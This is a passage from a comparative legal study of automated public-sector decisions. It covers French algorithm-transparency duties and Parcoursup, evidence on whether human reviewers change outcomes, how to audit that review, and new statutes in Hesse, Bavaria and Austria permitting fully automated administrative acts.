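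The penalty therefore depends on what part software played in the decision, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to find out. A trader who receives a refusal without any notice cannot tell whether software decided alone, helped an official or played no part. The refusal is void if software decided alone, but if an official took a meaningful part, she has to persuade a court that leaving out the notice was serious enough to annul the decision. Ducros and colleagues think she should succeed, because without the notice she cannot find out the rules behind the decision, much as if the authority had given no reasons. The argument is reasonable, but French courts have hardly ever accepted it.

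### From APB to Parcoursup

University admissions are France's best-known example of automated decisions. From 2011, a national system called Admission post-bac (APB) allocated places on degree courses that were in principle open to everyone with a school-leaving certificate. When a course had more applicants than places, the software ranked them by school district, then by the order in which they had listed their choices, then by family situation, and broke any remaining ties with a random number. The universities had no influence on the outcome.

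According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, the ministry wanted to spare staff from processing hundreds of thousands of applications and to protect applicants from inconsistent treatment and favouritism. But APB took no account of what applicants had studied or how well they had done. In August 2017 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, gave the ministry formal notice to change the system. It objected that full automation violated the 1978 act, and that rejected applicants who complained got a standard letter with no information about the algorithm.

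APB could easily have met the conditions that the Conseil constitutionnel approved a year later. People had written its rules, they did not change by themselves, and an official could have explained any result briefly. The ministry would have had to add a notice and a proper appeal. Meeting the 2018 conditions would not have answered the complaint that a lottery is a poor way to choose students, because they ensure only that people can learn the criteria. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, dealt with that complaint in December 2017, when it held that the ministry could draw lots only exceptionally, to separate a small number of applicants, because the education code listed the permitted criteria.

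Parliament replaced APB with Parcoursup in March 2018. Applicants list up to ten choices without ranking them. For an oversubscribed open course, a committee at the university examines the applications and the head of the university decides. A national algorithm then works out the order in which applicants receive offers from the universities' rankings and from quotas for scholarship holders and applicants from outside the district. The ministry published information about this algorithm in May 2018.

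The rankings now come from thousands of separate courses, many of which use software. The ministry offers a spreadsheet in which a course's committee gives weights to school marks and teachers' assessments, and half of the courses used it in 2019. The committee also has to enter its own mark after reading the applicant's file. Parcoursup's ethics committee objected to calling these spreadsheets "local algorithms" because they only prepare the course committees' discussions. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reported in February 2020 that the course committees' work was increasingly automated and called for publication of the algorithms used for the first sorting.

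Parliament had exempted these tools from the duties in the code, so a university did not have to mention the algorithm or publish its rules. It only had to tell applicants that, after a decision, they could ask for the criteria and the academic reasons. The government justified the exemption by the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. Bringing people back into the procedure therefore made part of it harder to inspect. One senator complained that parliament was replacing a criticised algorithm that was at least national with local ones that were "somewhat opaque".

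### The 2020 decision on the universities' algorithms

The student union UNEF asked several universities for their ranking methods and source code. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to hand them over, but the Conseil d'État overturned the order in June 2019. It held that, under the exemption, only applicants could get access, and only to the criteria used for their own application. UNEF, which had also sued the universities of Réunion and Corsica, then challenged the exemption itself before the Conseil constitutionnel.

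In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the court recognised for the first time a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It derived this right from article 15 of the Declaration of 1789, under which society may ask every public official to account for their administration. Parliament may limit the right for reasons of general interest, if the limits are proportionate.

The court accepted the secrecy of deliberations as such a reason. It also thought the limits were mild for applicants, who see the general criteria before they apply and can ask for the weightings after a refusal. It also relied on the fact that an algorithm could not be the only basis for the decision, because a committee and then the head of the university had to assess each application. But it held that keeping the criteria from everyone else even after admissions had closed would go too far. At the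 end of the procedure, each university must therefore publish the criteria it used and how far it used algorithms to apply them.

This was a partial victory for UNEF. An outsider can now compare the criteria of different courses and see, for example, whether one marks down applicants from certain schools. But the information comes too late for that year's applicants, and the universities can publish a report instead of the spreadsheet or the code. A general description of the criteria may not reveal errors that a researcher could find by running the tool.

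The court's reasoning also depends on the committees actually assessing the applications. If a committee enters the same mark for everyone in the compulsory column, the weighted school grades alone determine the ranking. The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, has since questioned how substantive such human involvement is. An applicant who could prove that the decision rested on the spreadsheet's calculation alone would have a strong argument that the stricter conditions of 2018 apply.

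The state has also resisted disclosure at the national level. At a hearing in March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2026), the MP Philippe Latombe said that a court had let the administration withhold Parcoursup's algorithm because publication could expose security flaws. CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, had favoured publication. The ministry published information on the national algorithm in 2018, so the dispute probably concerned further parts of the code. Under the 2018 decision, if security prevents an authority from disclosing how an algorithm works, the authority cannot let that algorithm decide alone. Parcoursup avoids this bar only because people take part in its decisions.

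### What happens when authorities ignore the duties

The best evidence on compliance comes from Ducros and colleagues, who looked for every judgment between June 2022 and August 2024 in which somebody had invoked L. 311-3-1. They found 163, only one of which annulled a decision because the notice was missing. In that judgment, dated 6 December 2022, the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise annulled a demand for the repayment of housing benefit. The next day the same court dismissed two other claims in which the same lawyer had relied on the provision.

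Of the 163 cases, 161 concerned social benefits. The family benefit offices give each recipient a risk score and use it to choose whom to check. If a check shows that someone received too much, the office demands the money back. The claimants argued that the demand was based on an algorithm and that the office should have disclosed this in the demand. Most courts replied that the score only triggers the check, and that a sworn officer decides after looking at the evidence.

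This reply is defensible for the repayment demand, because an officer who found undeclared income would demand the money whatever had prompted the check. But it leaves claimants without notice of the score, which determines who is checked. Some of the courts' other reasons are weaker. In five judgments, the courts blamed claimants for failing to prove that an algorithm was involved, although the claimants didn't know because they had received no notice. In eight judgments, the courts suggested that the duty applies only to fully automated decisions, which confuses the code with the 1978 act. The Conseil d'État has said that the duty applies when an algorithm is the basis of a decision "in whole or in part".

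After the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, claimants may do better to challenge the score itself. Ducros and colleagues point out that the CJEU treated the credit score as a decision separate from the bank's refusal. A benefit recipient could likewise challenge her selection for a check, but she would have to show that being checked affects her significantly. Fifteen organisations challenged the scoring system before the Conseil d'État in October 2024, and the case was still pending when the study appeared.

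One success in 163 cases is less bad than it sounds, because a single lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimants in about 90 per cent of them, and the missing notice was usually one argument among several. In roughly four cases out of ten, the claimants won at least in part on another ground. The figures are also weak evidence about fully automated decisions, since an officer had made the demand in most of these cases. The study does show that an authority which uses a score runs almost no risk in court by leaving out the notice.

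Asking for information directly worked no better. In 2023 the researchers requested details of fourteen algorithms used by public bodies and companies, from one that opens a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They received six substantive replies. Five were refusals, and in the sixth the public employment service, then called Pôle Emploi, sent the source code of a tool that prioritises jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests are too few to give a reliable disclosure rate, but some of the systems were very simple, so technical difficulty can hardly explain why so little was disclosed.

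Soizic Pénicaud, a co-founder of the volunteer group Observatoire des algorithmes publics, told the parliamentary hearing in 2026 that the family benefit score is a simple logistic regression. The benefit offices could explain it to anyone, but they have not published the exact criteria. The 2018 decision addresses authorities that cannot explain their algorithms, but many French authorities apparently could explain theirs and do not do so.

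Pénicaud told the Assemblée nationale that information on public algorithms is still patchy and that authorities face no penalty for ignoring their transparency duties. She suggested giving CADA more powers and resources. It needs the resources in any case. Anyone who wants to sue for source code must first go to CADA, so its opinions would show how often authorities refuse to release it. But when one of the researchers asked for all the opinions, CADA found that it had neither the software nor the staff to anonymise them. It gave itself a year to release the older ones and missed the deadline.

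## Testing whether human review changes outcomes

In most of the French benefit cases, the authority could reply that a sworn officer had made the decision. Any authority can make the same reply if it adds a person who approves what the software proposes. It has a reason to do so under all three rules, because a city with a real human decision-maker needs no authorising law and is not subject to the German bar on discretion or the French conditions on sensitive data and secret algorithms.

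A court can check from documents whether the reviewer had the authority, information and time to reach a different result. It is harder to find out whether reviewers change wrong decisions, and the evidence so far is mostly discouraging.

### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, and most of them were offered nothing. The software calculated the profile from 24 answers. Eight of these, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview. The counsellor could then change the result.

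Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3 per cent) had changed a profile at least once, so ignorance of the option cannot explain the low figure.

An override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors reviewers can have corrected. Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, or 58 in every 10,000. If the software had put 500 of every 10,000 people in the wrong profile, at least 442 of them would have stayed there, even if every change corrected an error.

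There is little reason to think that the software was right often enough for a low override rate to be harmless. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

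The working conditions explain the counsellors' behaviour better. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. Counsellors had to type in a justification only if they changed a profile, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

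The Austrian employment service's monitoring targeted advisers who accepted every score, whereas the Polish system pressured counsellors who disagreed. An authority that records overrides should therefore question some approvals too.

The Polish figure understates how much counsellors influenced the result, because they also decided which answers to enter. For example, the list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the problem was lacking an address, and poor "self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to put homeless people in the third profile whatever their score. But this influence was not a check on the software. The unemployed could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they could not correct them, and they had no right to appeal against the profile.

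Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, concludes from the Polish case that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee an algorithm. People's natural trust in machines is therefore not the only reason reviewers fail. A counsellor who had five minutes and would have to justify disagreeing could sensibly accept a profile she did not trust.

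An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. They departed from it almost nine times as often as the Polish counsellors did, but we cannot tell from either figure how often the officials should have disagreed.

### The pupil with a score of zero

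A single case can sometimes be more informative than a rate. The French system Affelnet helps allocate hundreds of thousands of pupils to upper secondary schools each year. It awards points for factors such as school results, but a local education official, assisted by a commission, is supposed to make the decision. In 2021, Affelnet rejected all of one girl's choices in the first round. Her parents were surprised because her marks were good, so they asked for the data behind the decision, which showed that the system had recorded 0.000 points for her school results.

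*Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, describes the case. The education authority corrected the mistake and explained that a zero could mean a pupil was exempt or had been absent. The ombudsman replied that such an unusual value should have made somebody check. The authority also produced no evidence that the commission had looked at the case or given an opinion. The ombudsman concluded that the decision had been fully automated, and suspected that many other Affelnet decisions were too.

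The conclusion about this pupil is convincing, since almost anyone who read her file would have noticed the zero. The suspicion about other pupils is plausible but much less certain, because it rests on one complaint. However, few people would discover such an error. This one was found only because the parents knew their daughter's marks and thought to ask for the data.

The ombudsman's report says that clicking "approve" without checking the result does not count as human intervention. It suggests that an official could instead do the same task as the algorithm and choose between the two answers if they differ. The ombudsman also doubts that reviewers can examine files properly when there are very many, as with the 14,777 applications that one Paris law degree received through Parcoursup in 2018.

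The ombudsman wants binding criteria for human intervention and tests of whether it works. The Conseil d'État had already recommended criteria in 2014. If none are adopted, the report suggests considering a test proposed by the legal scholar Liane Huttner, based on the software's output instead of the official's conduct. Under this test, the rules on full automation apply if the output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve alone as the decision. A Polish profile or a list of the sixty traders who get a pitch would meet the test, but a hygiene risk score of 80 would not, because somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

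An advantage of Huttner's test is that a court could apply it before the authority has made any decisions, without needing evidence of how officials reviewed cases. But the test doesn't distinguish a careful official from one who approves everything. It also misses scores like SCHUFA's, which need interpreting in theory but determine the decision in practice. Under this test, many French social services could no longer use software with directly applicable results unless the law on sensitive data changed, because they use data on disability. The report accepts that this law would need to be reconsidered.

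### Experiments on reviewers

Researchers can rarely tell from field data which decisions were wrong. In an experiment, they can deliberately give people wrong advice and see who follows it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. So reviewers do harm by overruling good advice as well as through automation bias, and if the software is usually right, they have many more chances to overrule good advice than to follow bad advice.

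The experiment tested only whether people act on incorrect information, not whether they notice a problem that the system fails to point out, which is what went wrong with Affelnet.

Officials may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence" and distinguish it from automation bias in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). A market official might accept a low ranking for a newcomer she already distrusts but question the same ranking for a trader she has known for years. Her override rate would suggest that she was reviewing the rankings properly, even though her review made the allocation less fair.

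The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

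In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third received no AI advice, a third received advice from a fair model, and a third received advice from a generic one. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by that model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it in favour of applicants they already preferred.

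EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, reported in an earlier summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", so the advice may have had only a modest influence. But oversight works as a safeguard only if reviewers reject bad advice more often than good advice, and these reviewers did not.

The results may not fully apply to public authorities. Participants earned money by picking strong performers, whereas an official has a legal duty not to discriminate. But participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and public bodies can create similar pressure. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that issued demands for repayment of welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but they had targets for the number sent, and many processed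 them without a proper review.

Explanations do not always help reviewers. The EDPS describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians made significantly worse choices when an incorrect recommendation came with a simple explanation.

The software in the last two experiments was much simpler than today's language models, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The finding about explanations may matter more now, because a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. An authority that wants officials to review such a model's advice should test those officials on that model rather than rely on results from older systems.

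### What review does to 10,000 decisions

In a hypothetical example, software makes 10,000 decisions and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers look at every case and catch a fifth of the errors, but they also wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

Of the 10,000 decisions, 500 are initially wrong. The reviewers correct 100 of these but also overturn 95 of the 9,500 correct decisions. That leaves 495 errors, only five fewer than without review. At three minutes per case, the review takes 500 hours, or 100 hours for each net error removed.

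Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Here the left side is 0.0100 and the right side 0.0095, so the reviewers barely help.

If the software improves, the same reviewers can add more errors than they correct. If 2 per cent of 10,000 cases are wrong before review, there are 200 errors. The reviewers correct 40 of these and add 98, which leaves 258.

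Reviewing fewer cases may be better. Suppose a filter picks out 1,000 unusual cases that contain 300 of the original 500 errors, and the reviewers are no more skilled than before.

| Hypothetical figures | No review | Every case reviewed | 1,000 unusual cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the software | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 95 | 7 |
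| Errors at the end | 500 | 495 | 447 |

Reviewing a tenth of the cases removes more errors, because the reviewers see fewer correct decisions that they could change by mistake. They could also spend half an hour on each case in the same 500 hours, and would probably catch more than a fifth of the errors. The advantage depends on the filter, which has to select most of the wrong decisions before anyone has checked which ones are wrong.

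The law makes this arrangement harder to adopt because the 9,000 decisions that nobody reviews are fully automated, and the legal bars apply to them. An authority that has officials glance at all 10,000 cases can at least argue that Article 22 does not apply. It therefore has a legal reason to prefer that approach, even though it leaves 495 errors instead of 447.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If the 100 corrections restore benefits to people who would have lost their homes, and the 95 new errors are small overpayments, the review is well worth having. Such a difference in seriousness is less likely for market pitches, because each trader the city wrongly admits takes a place from someone else.

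### Whether requiring review can do harm

The best-known critique of oversight requirements is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that such requirements can legitimise flawed systems, because a government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. The requirements also let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause. The official who signed the decision may get the blame instead, even if she had no realistic chance of finding the error.

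European law makes this problem worse, because an authority that adds a reviewer may also escape the safeguards that an authorising law must contain. If the reviewer is ineffective but a court doesn't notice, the person affected is worse off than if the decision had been openly automated with a right to human intervention.

Authorities can design review to make it harder for officials to approve everything without thinking. The EDPS suggests that officials record their own judgment before they see the software's, or that two officials assess a case separately. Training can also include examples of the system's failures, since research has found that this reduces automation bias. But two independent assessments take more staff time than having one official decide without software, so an authority that bought the software to save time will want to reserve them for serious cases.

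Better review also cannot fix a system with the wrong purpose. A Polish counsellor with an hour for each interview might have assigned profiles more accurately, but people correctly placed in the third profile would still have received almost no help.

Green would therefore move the main check to an earlier stage. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic review approved this justification.

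This is the most persuasive part of Green's argument, because it applies whether or not a person signs the decision. Article 22, by contrast, requires the legislature to approve only systems that decide alone. In Poland, parliament had approved the three profiles but not the details of how the software assigned them. The constitutional court objected in 2018 that legislation should have specified the data used, and the government then abolished the system. An approval stage that covered the algorithm might have exposed its faults four years earlier.

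Approval in advance has its own weakness, because officials may review carefully during a trial but less carefully two years later. EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before use, but combines them with regular external audits.

Sampling is another alternative to reviewing everything. Officials examine a representative selection of decisions, as German tax offices do with returns, and use the errors they find to correct the system. This suits mass decisions, because officials may easily spot a pattern across 500 files, such as wrongly recorded zeros, that they would miss in one. But they usually find the error after the decision has taken effect, and people outside the sample get no individual protection, so an authority would still owe them a way to contest the decision. The EDPS recommends choosing samples that represent different groups and checking more cases where the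 risk is high or the software is uncertain.

Green's objection is a good reason to require testing of the software even when a person reviews its decisions. It is a weaker reason to abolish individual review, which can still help people whose circumstances the software did not cover. An authority that wants to rely on its reviewers should have to show that their review changes outcomes.

### What an auditor should measure

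An auditor needs at least four measures, because any one of them can look good when review is failing. The table's results come from the hypothetical example in which officials review all 10,000 decisions.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Result in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Record every change to the software's result | 195 of 10,000, or about 2% | Whether the changes were right |
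| Accuracy of overrides | Have another official decide the changed cases afresh | 100 of 195 right, or 51% | Errors that the reviewers left alone |
| Time per case | Record when reviewers open and close each file and its documents | 3 minutes on average | What reviewers did in that time |
| Results on planted errors | Add fictional cases with known mistakes | 20% caught | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

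The override rate, or how often officials change the software's result, is the easiest measure to collect. The Conseil d'État has called how often people approve a machine's results one of the main signs of automation bias, but the Défenseur des droits warns that statistics alone cannot show whether human intervention is real. An auditor should break the override rate down by official and by the direction of the change. If officials often turn approvals into refusals but almost never do the reverse, they are probably looking for cheating applicants rather than software errors.

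To judge accuracy, the second official should not see the software's result or the first official's. The auditor also needs a random sample of the decisions the reviewers accepted. In the example, 400 of the 9,805 accepted decisions are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 20 errors. Without this sample, the auditor would know that half of the overrides were right but not that the reviewers had missed four out of five errors.

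A reviewer who averages three minutes per case may have spent thirty seconds on each of nine cases and almost half an hour on the tenth, much as the market official spent most of the afternoon on traders near the line. It also helps to know whether the reviewer opened any document that the software had not used.

Airport security already uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them. A school authority could similarly give its reviewers the case of a fictional pupil with excellent reports and 0.000 points for her results. It would have to remove the fictional cases before they affected anyone's place, and use enough of them to estimate precisely how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to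 33 per cent.

Discretionary decisions need a different test, because there may be no single right answer. The city could have all its market officials choose sixty traders from the same applications, but show the software's ranking to only half of them. Suppose the officials who don't see the ranking differ from it on fifteen traders, and those who see it differ on only two. The ranking has then changed officials' decisions, even if each of them believes she made up her own mind.

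## Lifting the bar by statute in Hesse, Bavaria and Austria

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act forbids authorities from fully automating discretionary decisions. This applies even to an authority whose reviewers change almost nothing and which might prefer to automate openly and save the cost of review. But section 35a is an ordinary statute, and each German state chooses the procedural rules for its own authorities. Hesse and Bavaria have both moved away from the federal rule. Austria, where a human had to approve every written decision, changed its law in autumn 2026.

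### Hesse and settled practice

Hesse first copied section 35a word for word. The reason given in the bill, printed by the Hessischer Landtag (the state parliament), was that uniform wording lets the Federal Administrative Court review the state's rule. That court can correct the interpretation of a state's procedure act only where the wording matches the federal act. If a state writes its own rule on automated decisions, its highest administrative court therefore makes the final decision on how to interpret it.

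Hesse's newer law on AI in administration departs from this uniformity. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides from a German centre for digital government, outlines the law as of August 2025. Under the law, authorities should use AI where it makes their work better and more efficient, and they may use it unless a later section of the law restricts them. The slides also list duties to check results for plausibility and to give reasons for high-risk systems and profiling, as well as a transparency register.

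The outline allows fully automated AI decisions, but an authority may automate a discretionary decision only if it has a settled practice. The slides show the rule as it stood in August 2025, and a court would need the enacted wording.

Under such a rule, the aviation office could have automated its usual drone fee without waiting for a new regulation, but companies would not have received a published fee schedule.

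Suppose a Hessian city received 200 requests last year to waive a late fee because of a hospital stay of at least seven days, and officials granted 198 of them. Of 20 requests based on shorter stays, they granted 11. The practice for longer stays looks settled, so the city could let software decide those requests, but it would have to leave requests based on shorter stays to an official. This division is sensible because officials would keep the cases in which they had used their judgment. But a city that has never counted its decisions could not show that its practice is settled.

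The counter-exception has two weaknesses. The first is that it tends to preserve whatever practice existed when automation began. Officials who decide cases can notice that a rule of thumb has become unfair and drop it, but no official sees the typical cases once software decides them all.

The other concerns models trained on past decisions. If officials admitted hardly any newcomers to the market for ten years, a model trained on those decisions will find a very stable pattern. Following that pattern would still be unlawful, because newcomers must have a realistic chance of a pitch. A practice should therefore count as settled only if the city can state it in words and a court can check that it is lawful.

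### Bavaria's two sentences

Bavaria's state parliament passed the Fifth Modernisation Act on 2 December 2026 with the votes of the two governing parties, the CSU and the Free Voters. Much of the act concerns certified copies, small sewage plants and state decorations. The government's bill, Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), also adds two sentences on automation to the state's procedure act:

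- Article 10 permits authorities to conduct procedures with fully automatic equipment and to use AI, "subject to other requirements".
- Article 35 permits them to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic equipment.

The sentence in Article 35 begins like section 35a but omits its two conditions. It does not require a further legal provision, and it does not exclude discretion or a margin of assessment. The bill did not specify when the two sentences would take effect.

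Until now, an official had to take every decision in which a Bavarian authority had a choice, according to Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*, a news agency report on the debate. But the bill does not repeal any clause to that effect. Its statement of reasons never mentions discretion and describes both sentences as clarifications of a law that was already open to new technology. An opponent could therefore argue that the old limit survives.

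A court should reject that argument. Both sentences were already in the May draft, also called *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern*. On 7 July the state's administrative judges objected that the sentences covered discretion, and eight days later the government sent both to parliament unchanged. Supporters and opponents in parliament then treated discretion as the main point.

### The uses the government named

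Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the state chancellery, named subsidies, public procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses. Antenne Bayern adds vehicle registration and notes that the government has not yet decided where or when authorities will use the new power.

Several of these examples have little to do with discretion. Car registration involves none, and federal law already allows software to do it. An applicant is normally entitled to a building permit if the plans comply with the rules. Awarding a public contract is usually not an administrative act in Germany. Subsidies and markets are better examples, because the authority often has to choose among applicants who all qualify.

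The opposition parties voted against the act. Johannes Becher of the Greens called it a blank cheque for AI and wanted people to decide wherever a case calls for experience and tact. Horst Arnold of the SPD predicted a flood of lawsuits that would merely move the bureaucracy into the courts. *Stellungnahme des Bayerischen Philologenverbandes zum Entwurf des Fünften Modernisierungsgesetzes Bayern* (2026), a comment from a teachers' association, welcomed the efficiency gains. It also proposed labels on AI decisions, human review on request and a pilot limited to decisions without discretion, none of which the two sentences contain.

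### The judges' objection

The most serious criticism comes from the Bavarian administrative judges' association, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen. In its letter to the state chancellery, *Deregulierung und Entbürokratisierung* (2026), the association doubts that a probability-based AI system can weigh the considerations in an individual case or give the reasons that the procedure act requires for a discretionary decision.

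They also doubt that courts could review the result. Under section 114 of the federal code on administrative courts, a judge checks whether the authority stayed within the limits of its discretion and used it for the purpose for which the law granted it, but may not replace the authority's choice just because another would be better. The judge therefore has to know what the authority considered. If an official refuses a trader because she paid her fees late twice, the court can ask whether that is true and whether it is relevant. If a model refuses her and nobody knows on what basis, it is unclear which considerations the court should examine.

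Herrmann replied to the opposition but not to the judges. He argued that AI gives decisions a broader knowledge base, that people make mistakes too, and that courts already overturn some of their decisions. He also said the act is not a comprehensive law on AI use, and compared its critics to people who would have opposed email thirty years ago.

The judges were asking how a court would discover a wrong decision. The point about human error is fair, but it concerns how often decisions are wrong. The government also stressed that people can still sue, but this does not solve the problem the judges describe, which arises in the lawsuit.

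The objection is much stronger against some systems than others. If officials wrote a points system, the table of points contains the considerations, and a court can review them more easily than an official's thoughts. A language model would produce written reasons, and arguably a court should hold the authority to them, as it does when an official writes them. This would work only if somebody at the authority took responsibility for the text. The act could have permitted points systems and excluded models that nobody can explain, but it treats them alike.

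### Bavarian authorities that apply federal law

German states carry out most federal statutes through their own authorities. For example, the federal Trade Code entitles traders to take part in an officially designated market but lets the organiser turn some away if space is short. A Bavarian city's choice among ninety traders may therefore rest on federal law.

Bavaria's permission to automate discretionary decisions extends in principle to decisions under federal law. Freistaat Bayern's *Bayerisches Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (1976) applies to the public-law activity of state and municipal authorities, whether they are applying state or federal law. The federal procedure act does not apply where a state has its own. According to the bill's reasons, another of its amendments, on objections by third parties, covers decisions under federal law wherever Bavarian procedure applies. Nothing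 in the wording of Articles 10 and 35 suggests a narrower scope for automation.

The new sentence has consequences well beyond markets. Bavarian immigration offices mostly follow the state's procedure act when they apply the federal Residence Act, which grants discretion in many places. They could therefore rely on the new sentence unless the Residence Act provides otherwise.

Tax offices and social authorities follow the federal tax and social codes, so a Bavarian benefits office still needs an official for discretionary decisions. Bavaria can permit software to exercise discretion elsewhere, but it cannot change section 114, which is federal law, so its courts must apply the same standard to the result as before.

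### How Austria authorises automation

Austria started from a stricter rule than Germany. The Austrian federal government's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the bill, state that section 18 of the General Administrative Procedure Act required a human to approve every decision, and describe this approval as an official act of will in the individual case. Full automation was therefore impossible even where the law left the authority no discretion. Karl Zeidler had argued for the same requirement in Germany in 1959.

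The Nationalrat, the main chamber of parliament, voted to change this on 23 September 2026. Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026) reports that the three governing parties, ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS, voted in favour and the FPÖ and the Greens voted against. The second chamber, the Bundesrat, approved the law on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The law takes effect at the end of the day on which the government publishes it in the law gazette.

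The new section 18a does not itself name any decision that software may take. Österreichische Bundesregierung's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, the bill of June 2026, sets out what has to happen first:

1. The highest competent authority, such as a federal minister, lists the suitable subject matters in an ordinance. If it has not done so, the authority that decides the cases may issue the ordinance itself.
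2. Each subject must suit full automation, given the facts, the legal questions and the state of the art. Appeals are excluded.
3. An authority tests the system before use and documents the test.
4. The authority publishes on its website what it automates. It may use the system only in procedures that begin afterwards.
5. While the system runs, the authority must be able to intervene and must keep checking that the decisions are lawful.

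Every decision must also carry a notice that it was fully automated. The notice matters more because the same bill drops the general duty to name the official who approved a decision.

The law extends section 18a to penal orders and to anonymous penalty notices for minor offences. It also permits some decisions without an application, when the case involves only one party and the authority can obtain all the facts automatically. Austria already pays family allowance this way.

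### Discretion and learning systems in section 18a

Section 18a does not mention discretion, so any limit on automating discretionary decisions has to come from the suitability test, whereas in section 35a it comes from the two conditions. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, named fee notices and general subsidies as examples. Fee notices usually leave the authority no choice, but subsidies often do. An ordinance could probably cover a subsidy that goes to everyone who meets published criteria. If it covered the choice among ninety traders, a trader could argue that the subject was unsuitable and the ordinance therefore unlawful.

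Because the test refers to the state of the art, a subject that is unsuitable today can become suitable in three years without a vote in parliament. German tax law has the same flexibility, but in Austria a public authority has to issue a new ordinance, which people can read and challenge.

The section does not mention self-learning systems either. It requires the authority to have a "determining influence" on the automated process and the system to be sufficiently traceable. A model that retrains every night would have difficulty meeting both requirements. Retraining would also undermine the test phase, because the model deciding cases in March would no longer be the one the authority tested in January. This brings Austria close to the French rule on self-revising algorithms. A fixed language model could meet the requirements, depending on how much traceability a court considers sufficient.

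Members of parliament disagreed about what they were permitting. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that Wolfgang Gerstl of the ÖVP promised in the debate that no decision would simply be left to an AI. Muna Duzdar of the SPÖ described the law as automating data and information that authorities already have, but section 18a contains no such limit. The independent member Veit Dengler asked for a legal distinction between automation and generative AI. This would have made the law clearer to voters, but parliament did not adopt it.

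### The objection that voids the decision

A person who receives an automated decision in Austria can object within two weeks, without having to show that the decision was wrong. The objection voids the decision. The authority must then decide again without using section 18a or the summary procedure that skips the investigation, so an official has to look into the facts.

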